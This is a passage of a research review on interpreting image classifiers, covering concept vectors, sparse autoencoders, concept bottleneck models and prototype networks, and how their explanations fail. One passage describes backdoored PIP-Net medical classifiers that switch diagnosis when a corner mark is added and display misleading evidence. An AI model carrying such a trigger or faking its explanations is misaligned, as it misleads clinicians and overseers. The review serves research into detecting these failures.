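$$\text{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_{x} |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_{x} |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|},$$

where $M(x)$ is the area of image $x$ in which the unit is strongly active and $L_C(x)$ is the area outlined for concept $C$. IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

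Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. When the two areas are the same size, a score of 0.04 means they share only about 8% of their pixels. The best examples they show reach only 0.30, or about 46%. In the ResNet they tested, a small fraction of the units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit.

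Freiesleben finds these numbers unimpressive, and they are too low to justify labelling a unit "head" without qualification, but they are better than chance. If the two areas each covered 1% of the pixels and fell independently at random, the expected score would be about 0.005, an eighth of the threshold. Bau and colleagues found that rotating the embedding made the matches worse, which fits Khosla and Williams's finding that the axes of an opaque network are not entirely arbitrary.

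The evidence on functional role is harder to interpret. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on individual classes by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben counts this against the view that the units represent concepts. But 37 units in the ResNet matched "airplane", and removing one might have little effect because the other 36 still work. Freiesleben predicts that removing all 37 would also have only a minor effect. Testing this prediction would be more informative than removing units one at a time, because the group could meet both criteria even if no single unit did.

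Other experiments suggest that networks don't need specialised units. Leavitt and Morcos added a training penalty that could increase or decrease how selectively units responded to particular classes. Decreasing selectivity sometimes improved accuracy, while increasing it made accuracy worse. Training a more accurate network therefore won't necessarily produce readable units.

### Concept vectors

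A concept spread over many units may still correspond to a single direction in embedding space. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced a method for finding such directions. To find the direction for stripes, researchers run images with and without stripes through the trained network and fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups of embeddings. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the embeddings of striped images.

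The same researchers also proposed a test of whether the direction affects predictions, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For a class $k$, such as zebras, it calculates

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[\nabla \log p_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C > 0\big],$$

where $X_k$ is a set of zebra photographs, $f(x)$ is the embedding of photograph $x$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to "zebra". The bracketed term counts as 1 if a small step in the direction of $v_C$ makes "zebra" more probable, and as 0 otherwise. A score of 0.9 therefore means that moving the embedding towards stripes would help in 90% of the photographs. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that one network associated aprons with women.

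This comes closer to testing functional role than network dissection, because it concerns the effect of a change inside the network. However, the score does not reflect the size of the effect. A concept that raised the probability of "zebra" by a millionth in every photograph would score 1, the same as a decisive one.

The vector may also represent the wrong concept. Freiesleben gives the example of an image collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it to recognize basketballs may find the direction for "orange" instead, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Finding a direction is also not strong evidence that the network has learned a concept. In an embedding with 512 numbers, a linear boundary can separate up to 513 images into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss, barring special arrangements of the embedded images.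 Researchers therefore have to check the vector on images they didn't use to fit it.

Like linear probes, the method can test only concepts for which people have labelled examples, so it would miss a texture that nobody has named.

### Why training may not produce human concepts

Freiesleben and König call it a misconception that deep networks accidentally learn the concepts that people use. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many tasks. A bird classifier doesn't have to communicate and has only one task, and it can ignore the bird's anatomy if a shortcut such as the background is enough to identify the species. Some common training methods also discourage a network from representing a concept in a single unit. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, which penalises a network that depends too much on any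 one of them.

The dropout part of this argument applies only to single units, because a direction spread over a hundred units survives when a few of them are off. Ordinary training also supplies some human concepts directly, as class labels. A network that classifies clay-colored sparrows accurately has to distinguish them somehow, so the open question is whether it also contains intermediate concepts, such as beaks and wing bars.

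The behaviour of trained networks suggests that they contain some concepts people can understand and others they can't. Researchers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the network has learned general patterns, since accidental features of one dataset would be of little use elsewhere. But these patterns needn't be ones that people use. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on laces, which people also notice, or on a texture typical of sweaters, which people rarely use.

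Adversarial examples are evidence that opaque networks use some concepts people don't. In one well-known example, researchers added noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified it as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such changes exploit features that predict the class in ordinary photographs but that people don't use. Freiesleben adds that a person would go by the panda's shape despite any gibbon-like texture, so even where the network has the same features as people, it may not rank them the same way. He speculates that there are many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

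### Sparse autoencoders

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cats and cars. Early researchers tried to reverse-engineer this network, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes how polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, became a serious obstacle. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

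The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A made-up example with two numbers and three concepts shows how this can work:

| Photograph shows | Embedding | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wing | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tail | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
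| Beak and wing | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither number in the embedding corresponds to a single concept; the first, for example, responds to all three. We can recover the concepts by taking the dot product of the embedding with each of the three concept directions and replacing negative results with zero. This works perfectly when a photograph shows one concept. When it shows two, the method detects both at half strength, and when it shows all three, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

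In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find them. It converts an embedding $a$ into a longer list of features $h$ and then tries to reconstruct the embedding:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^{\top}(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^{\top} h + b_D$$

The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

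$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which favours using only a few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Gorton applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1.

Unlike concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder needs no examples of named concepts, so it could find a texture that nobody thought to look for. But its features have no names, so someone has to look at the images that activate each feature and guess what they have in common. The features may not mean anything to people, because the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the network's activations from a few features at a time.

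### M-CBM: a bottleneck from an opaque network's features

If an opaque network already contains the concepts needed for its task, we should be able to build a good concept bottleneck model from them. De Santis and colleagues tested this with the Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM). They froze the backbone of a trained opaque network and fitted a sparse autoencoder to its embeddings. For each feature, they showed the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activated the feature strongly and ten that didn't, and asked it for a short name for the feature.

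De Santis and colleagues treat such a name as only a hypothesis about the feature, so they train a new layer to score the concept rather than using the feature itself as the score. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and the new layer, which sits on the frozen backbone, learns to predict those marks. A final layer then predicts the class from the concept scores. For the bird dataset, this produced 278 concepts at about 16 cents each.

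Because even random scores can give high accuracy if there are enough of them, De Santis and colleagues control how many concepts each prediction uses. They multiply each concept's score by its weight, take absolute values, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, the count is three. They compared models at an average count of five:

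| Dataset | Opaque network | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

M-CBM lost 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points compared with the opaque network, and beat the earlier models on every dataset. Those models took their concepts from other sources, such as a language model's suggestions. For skin lesions, the suggestions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which no network could learn from the photographs. M-CBM avoids this problem by taking its concepts from the network's own features.

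M-CBM's concepts were also easier to predict. On birds, its concept scores had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the strongest earlier model. But GPT-4.1 named and marked M-CBM's concepts, while the earlier model's marks came from an object detector that may have been less accurate. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

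In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced M-CBM's concept names with random words. Accuracy on birds was clearly lower at three to five concepts per prediction, but the difference mostly disappeared at ten or more. The names contributed something, but only in models with very short explanations.

These results are good evidence that an opaque embedding contains enough nameable information to do most of the network's task, but weaker evidence that the network uses the same concepts. M-CBM learned its final weights from the correct labels, so it could reach similar accuracy in a different way. To meet Freiesleben's functional criterion, researchers would have to remove a concept from the opaque network itself and check whether its predictions change as the concept's name suggests.

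### AnyBottle: choosing the concepts that a teacher uses

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use the opaque network's predictions to help choose concepts. They start with a frozen backbone and a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features. They train an opaque classifier, the teacher, on the same backbone, then build a small bottleneck one feature at a time.

In each round, they find the images for which the bottleneck reproduces the teacher's outputs worst, and the regions of those images that mattered to the teacher but not to the bottleneck. Features that are active in these regions go on a shortlist. Let $c_j$ be the list of feature $j$'s strengths across all the images, and let $R$ be the part of the teacher's outputs that a weighted sum of the current concepts can't reproduce. The next feature is the one with the highest

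$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}.$$

The numerator is large if the feature tends to be strong where the current concepts fall short, and dividing by $\lVert c_j \rVert$ keeps features from being chosen just because their values are large. On a dataset of ten everyday categories, the 11th round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

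The teacher guides only this selection, and Stammer and colleagues then train the final weights on the correct labels. They also train the model to classify using only the first few concepts on its list, so that it can stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

AnyBottle matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on four of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on the other two, dog breeds and skin lesions. On five of the six, it used between a sixteenth and a sixtieth as many features as a linear probe on the full autoencoder. Averaged over the image datasets, guided selection used 145 concepts and fell 0.4 points short of the teacher, compared with 231 concepts and 2.1 points for random selection.

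An experiment with text shows why similar accuracy doesn't imply similar reasoning. Stammer and colleagues used a weak teacher's behaviour to guide the construction of a bottleneck that classified sentences from medical abstracts. The bottleneck reached 43.8% accuracy, about 16 points more than the teacher, so it can't have been a close copy. Agreement on individual inputs, including those the teacher gets wrong, would be a better measure of whether the two use the same concepts.

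AnyBottle's concepts may not exist in every opaque network. The researchers adjusted the sparse autoencoder to preserve the teacher's outputs, which can change the features. The image backbone is also a version of CLIP, a network trained to place pictures near matching text, so human language influenced the embedding from the start. M-CBM used ordinary ResNets as backbones, so its results are more relevant to networks trained only on class labels. Stammer and colleagues also warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, their method will faithfully select a concept for that shortcut.

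### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders address polysemantic neurons, but in late 2026 several researchers questioned whether such neurons are common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. He says the neuron for cats and cars detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases help test that explanation, because a person who has seen almost any two pictures could name something they have in common.

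Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then starts detecting related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last patterns look unrelated because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

The essay covers image networks as well as language models, so it applies directly to the backbones of prototype models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. Cammarata reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If others confirm this, designers may have made opaque networks much easier to interpret without trying to.

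For language models, the essay's estimates come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*. The audit treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles", so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two readable poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, after a 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one main meaning" affects the result much more. Mowshowitz notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

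Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he thinks Cammarata applies it too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study of language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Across their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

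This finding is closer to Freiesleben's functional criterion, especially because Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to check their interpretations. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The result supports the redundancy explanation for the airplane units, since removing one neuron can have little effect even when many readable neurons contribute to the same prediction. The evidence comes from language models, though, and similar experiments on bird classifiers might give different results.

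Even if people can understand every neuron, a prediction may involve too many for a person to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse units of computation. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at a time raised a measure of prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same error limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. By comparison, an M-CBM prediction depends mostly on about five concepts.

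### Whether the prediction has to pass through the concepts

Suppose that researchers extract the same concepts from an opaque network as a transparent model uses. The two models still differ in what else can affect the prediction. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the embedding, so in an opaque network with final weights $V$, the class scores are

$$Va = V\hat{a} + V(a - \hat{a}).$$

The first term comes from the readable features. The second comes from whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and the network uses it too.

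Suppose an opaque network scores the clay-colored sparrow three points above the Brewer's sparrow, with two points from a feature for wing bars and one from the remainder. A birder who sees that the wing bars are only an effect of the light can switch the feature off, but the network will still score the clay-colored sparrow one point higher. If a bottleneck model's whole lead came from the wing-bar score, the same correction would remove it. In a real case from De Santis and colleagues, M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, and setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis.

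Nanda's second worry about readable neurons, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their understanding is complete. A bottleneck gives that guarantee for its final step, because the listed scores are the only inputs. However, it also reduces accuracy, by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points in M-CBM's case.

Passing $\hat{a}$ instead of $a$ to the final weights can be enough to turn an opaque network into a model of this kind. The backbone and embedding stay the same, and the concept scores remain as hard to trace back to the pixels as before.

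## Do image parts that look alike to the network look alike to people?

Image parts that the network treats as similar often look alike to people, but researchers have found many exceptions, some in ordinary photographs. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing pairs of image patches whose embeddings are close together. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such a pair explains something to a person only if patches have close embeddings exactly when they look similar to people.

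If patches can look similar to the network but not to people, the display may pair a sparrow's head with a piece of bark, and the user won't know what the network matched. In the reverse case, the user may see two nearly identical heads and wrongly expect a high score. If such mismatches can occur, even a sensible-looking pair is in doubt, because the match might depend on something the user can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues compare this with people who justify a judgement by pointing to two similar things, which works only if the listener finds them similar for the same reasons. Without that agreement, the user would have to interpret the network's embeddings, which weren't designed for people to read.

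Requiring the network and people to always agree on which image parts look alike is too strict. People disagree about borderline cases, and a network that separates clay-colored from Brewer's sparrows should detect differences that most people miss. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this problem by changing photographs so little that nobody would dispute that they show the same bird.

### A head on a stomach

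Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that match in the network also look alike to people. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones, then added noise to photographs that the networks classified correctly. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but in the noisy version it matched the bird's stomach, and more strongly than it had matched the head. The networks still predicted the right species for all the noisy photographs, so checking the predictions would not have revealed the problem.

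With the two ResNets, they measured how often this was possible on 200 photographs. They counted a success if noise could move the match of any of the five most similar prototypes to a different place. They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it:

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
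| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training prevented most of the false matches but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Few people would accept that loss in a bird classifier, but Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of the method, and a slower one might reduce accuracy less.

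The everyday risk is lower than these success rates, because someone has to calculate the noise for each photograph. Still, the experiment shows that image parts can be close in embedding space without looking at all alike.

### Compression as a hidden clue

The second experiment tested the other direction. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. A real dataset could easily end up like this by accident if its pictures came from different sources.

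The networks then classified compressed test photographs of these species and matched them to sensible-looking prototypes. When the researchers showed the networks uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarity scores fell sharply and by different proportions, so different prototypes scored highest.

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | All test photographs uncompressed |
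|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two tests differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, which make up about half of the total. Accuracy on those species must therefore have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The accuracies in the middle column are also higher than the 75.8% to 79.6% that the same networks reached when trained on normal photographs, probably because the networks could use the traces of compression to narrow the choice to half of the species.

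This is a more serious problem for the explanations than the noise, because the pairs looked convincing. A user who saw two matching heads would have concluded that the network recognised the head, and the display would have given no indication of compression.

This time the remedy reduced accuracy much less. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every photograph, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of being compressed. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76.3% to 77.7%, at most 1.9 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though not perfectly steady. But this kind of data augmentation requires designers to know which artefact to look for. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in ultrasound and magnetic resonance images, cause similar problems.

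### Mismatches in ordinary photographs

Some mismatches occur without added noise or compression. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from ProtoTree, a network that replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree. ProtoTree's similarity score is $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, so an exact match scores 1. In the example, a bird photograph scores between 0.960 and 0.993 against several prototypes that may look quite different to people. Elhadri and colleagues describe the gap between the network's measure of similarity and human perception of it as unresolved.

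Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found similar cases in ProtoPNet (*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, 2022). One prototype showed the neck of a rusty blackbird, but the best-matching regions in test photographs showed the eyes, the beak or the neck. In a network for everyday categories, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

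They also cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, and two of the three most similar prototypes then belonged to other species. Rotating the photograph by 25 degrees produced a match with a background prototype from another species. ProtoTree's decisions didn't change under the same edits. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such mismatches are, but they do show that mismatches can occur without a deliberate attack.

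### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek examined how misleading a prototype explanation can become without a large loss of accuracy. For the bird classifiers with car prototypes mentioned earlier, they used the transformer-based ProtoViT. They also made versions whose prototypes came from birds of species outside the dataset:

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
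|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the two larger backbones, car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 2.5 and 1.5 percentage points and did about as well as prototypes of unfamiliar birds. As with Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concept scores, the final weights can use similarities to 2,000 points in embedding space, whatever those points depict. A prototype network's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that its prototypes mean anything.

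Some of the car explanations look reasonable. One prototype pairs black wings with black car doors, and another matches orange birds to orange cars. In a correct prediction of a least auklet, the strongest evidence was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are guesses and attribute their appeal to confirmation bias, in which people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. The same could happen with bird prototypes, which are even easier to explain plausibly.

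PIP-Net was also tested on skin lesions and bone X-rays, using networks whose training had been tampered with. These networks changed their diagnosis on 75% to 91% of images when a small mark was added in a corner, while accuracy on unmarked images fell by 0.1 to 5.3 points. The displayed explanation usually didn't point to the mark. In another version, the network displayed convincing but false evidence for the new diagnosis. Looking through the prototypes beforehand wouldn't have exposed the tampering, because the images used to illustrate them contained no marks.

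A user therefore can't tell a manipulated network from an honestly trained one by checking that the explanations look sensible, though this doesn't prove that an honestly trained network gives false explanations. Baniecki and Biecek think that concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate in these ways, because people label the concepts in advance, but they didn't test this.

Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to abstain on unfamiliar images, a result that applies to the untampered design as well. Their medical networks treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

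### Where the evidence comes from

A prototype display also marks where in the photograph the match is, and this mark can be wrong even when the match is sensible. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, compared the box that ProtoPNet draws from its enlarged similarity map with the patch embedding's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the embedding. In most of the backbones that prototype networks use, the receptive field covers the whole image. The smallest they found, in VGG-19, covered about 70% of the image on average, but ProtoPNet draws its box around only the top 5% of pixels in the similarity map.

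The receptive field shows which pixels can affect the similarity score, but not how much each one does. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ranked pixels by importance using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, then deleted them in that order. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, deleting less than 2% of the image removed over 80% of the score. With VGG-19, and in ProtoTree, it took about 7%. A few pixels can therefore account for most of the score, but they may lie outside the box drawn around the image part.

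ProtoTree's own display was especially poor. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 2% of the image in the order given by the enlarged similarity map, the prototypes kept an average of 98% of their score. With relevance propagation, they kept about 77%. The display also made the network look worse than it was:

| Network | Display method | Prototypes on background | Matching test patches on background |
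|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Enlarged similarity map | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Relevance propagation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Enlarged similarity map | 15.4% | 23.3% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Relevance propagation | 10.0% | 16.6% |

The original ProtoTree display wrongly suggested that the network often recognised birds by their surroundings, when nearly all its matches involved the bird. Earlier work on ProtoPNet found the opposite error, where the display failed to show that the network relied on an irrelevant mark such as a watermark. Results like these led Schlinge and colleagues to use relevance propagation in their own comparison.

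Relevance propagation doesn't reduce accuracy, because it changes only the display. But it doesn't always make a match easier to understand. For a red-breasted merganser, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that relevance propagation highlighted the beak, while the prototype's box showed the back of the head.

### Measuring spatial misalignment

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested more directly whether a prototype's similarity score depends only on the pixels in its box. For each test photograph, they took the most similar prototype and changed only the pixels outside its box, choosing changes to weaken the match. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it should stay the same.

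They recorded how far the box moved (one minus the intersection over union of the old and new boxes) and what share of its score the prototype lost. They also developed a remedy. During training, each image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box blanked out. An extra loss term penalises the difference between the resulting similarity maps, $s$ and $\bar{s}$:

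$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2$$

The remedy also masks random rectangles in the training images, so that the network learns to work without the hidden areas. The table shows the best variant for each model, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. For TesNet, a prototype network that compares embeddings by direction, the best variant used only this random masking.

| Model | Training | Box moved | Score lost | Accuracy before and after the change |
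|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | With remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | Ordinary | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet | With remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Ordinary | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | With remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Ordinary | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% |
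| ProtoTree | With remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

All four models depended on pixels outside the box. But the changes to those pixels were chosen to do damage, and ProtoPNet's prototypes still kept about three quarters of their score on average. The remedy worked well for ProtoPNet and TesNet but hardly at all for ProtoPool's box. It didn't lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, and covering random rectangles without the extra loss term raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6%. The extra loss term lengthens training by about 40%.

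A good result on this benchmark doesn't prove that a prototype uses only the pixels in its box, because the network may resist small pixel changes while still using the whole image. Janusz and colleagues report that ProtoQuant's prototypes lost 6.80% of their score with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone but only 0.07% with a transformer, which they attribute to the stability of the transformer's global attention. Yet in Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, transformer-based prototype models often relied on parts of the image outside the regions they had highlighted.

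Carmichael and colleagues chose a stricter remedy, PixPNet, which limits the receptive field by taking patch embeddings from earlier layers of the backbone, where each embedding depends on less of the image. They also measured consistency (the share of prototypes that match the same labelled body part in at least 80% of photographs) and stability (how often the matched parts stay the same under random noise).

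| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% of image | 75.3% | 66.9 | 45.0 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 47.6 | 64.2 |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% | 56.4 | 64.7 |

With the tightest limit, accuracy was about 6.5 points lower than with no limit, though the backbones differ too, and stability was the lowest. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly locates object parts. That claim is plausible for the VGG-13 version, whose receptive field is about the size of a square with sides 31% as long as the photograph's, but hard to accept for a version in which each patch can depend on 70% of the image. The consistency score can't show whether the claim holds, because it uses the same 72-by-72-pixel area for every network, whatever its receptive field.

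Heat maps drawn from the network's receptive fields locate the pixels behind a prototype's score more precisely than ProtoPNet's enlarged maps do. Carmichael and colleagues started with random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by a heat map until the prototype's original score returned. For the VGG-13 version, this took 13.0% of the pixels with the receptive-field map and 84.1% with ProtoPNet's map.

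By 2026, designers had a more efficient way to control where prototypes could match, which Tomczyk and colleagues used in IsoPartFormer. It compares each part only with prototypes for the same part instead of searching the whole image for a match. A head prototype could match a stomach only if the network had first misclassified the stomach as the head.

### Colour, texture or shape?

Even a correctly placed box around a real match may not show the user which feature the network matched. A patch with a red throat has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the prototype may depend on any of them. *LucidPPN* (2024) and other work suggest the user's first guess could often be wrong. *LucidPPN* cites evidence that neural networks can lean towards texture and colour, while people lean towards shape.

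One way to find out what the network treats as alike is to change an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and measure how much a prototype's similarity score changes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* does this and adds an importance score for each property to the prototype's picture. Ma and colleagues object that this can still leave the meaning unclear, because a user who learns that texture matters doesn't know which texture.

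Their own remedy, ProtoConcepts, shows several training patches for each prototype, so that the user can look for what they have in common. To make this possible, they turn the prototype from a point into a ball in embedding space. If $d$ is the distance from a patch to the centre of the ball and $r$ sets the ball's size, the similarity score is

$$\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\; \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right).$$

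The second term caps the score, so all patches inside the ball count as equally similar. Any training patch in the ball can therefore illustrate the prototype, and the projection step is unnecessary.

In one comparison, ProtoPool with single pictures matched the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. It also matched a patch of the thrasher's underside, but it was unclear whether the belly or the background mattered. With several pictures, the belly pattern was clearly the common element. In another case, a single picture suggested that the network recognised male ruby-throated hummingbirds by their red throats. The additional pictures suggested a broader set of features, including the grey head and the change of colour towards the white breast.

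In nine comparisons, ProtoConcepts' accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the original model's to 1.2 points above it. But when Ma and colleagues started ProtoPool's balls too small, only about 61 of 202 contained any training patches, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% after they removed the empty ones. Balls that are too large may include patches that have little in common.

People given several pictures also did better in a small user study, but users still have to infer which shared property matters. Ten patches of yellow crowns share colour, position and feather texture, so a user may pick the wrong one. A more useful set would include patches that differ in everything except the relevant property, but training doesn't guarantee that such a set exists.

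*LucidPPN* instead divides the network, with one set of prototypes for colour and another for shape and texture together. Users can therefore separate colour from the other two features, but they still can't separate shape from texture. Carretero and colleagues found that it had the highest prototype consistency among the models they compared on CUB-200-2011. They suggest this may be partly because its training used automatically generated outlines of body parts. If so, the result is only indirect evidence that separating colour helps.

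### Are these faults special to prototype networks?

Deep networks in general are sensitive to small changes, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that a prototype model was as vulnerable to attack as ordinary networks on images of ballots, judged by accuracy alone. Some researchers had hoped that prototypes would offer protection, because an attacker would have to change the explanation as well as the prediction.

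Ordinary networks can also respond to combinations of parts that make little sense to people. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a test that combines pieces of six images that the network does not assign to a chosen class. An ordinary ResNet-50 assigned the combined image to the chosen class for 71.0% of the classes tested. Adversarial training reduced that share to 42.9% and lowered the average probability for the chosen class from 0.619 to 0.190. As in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

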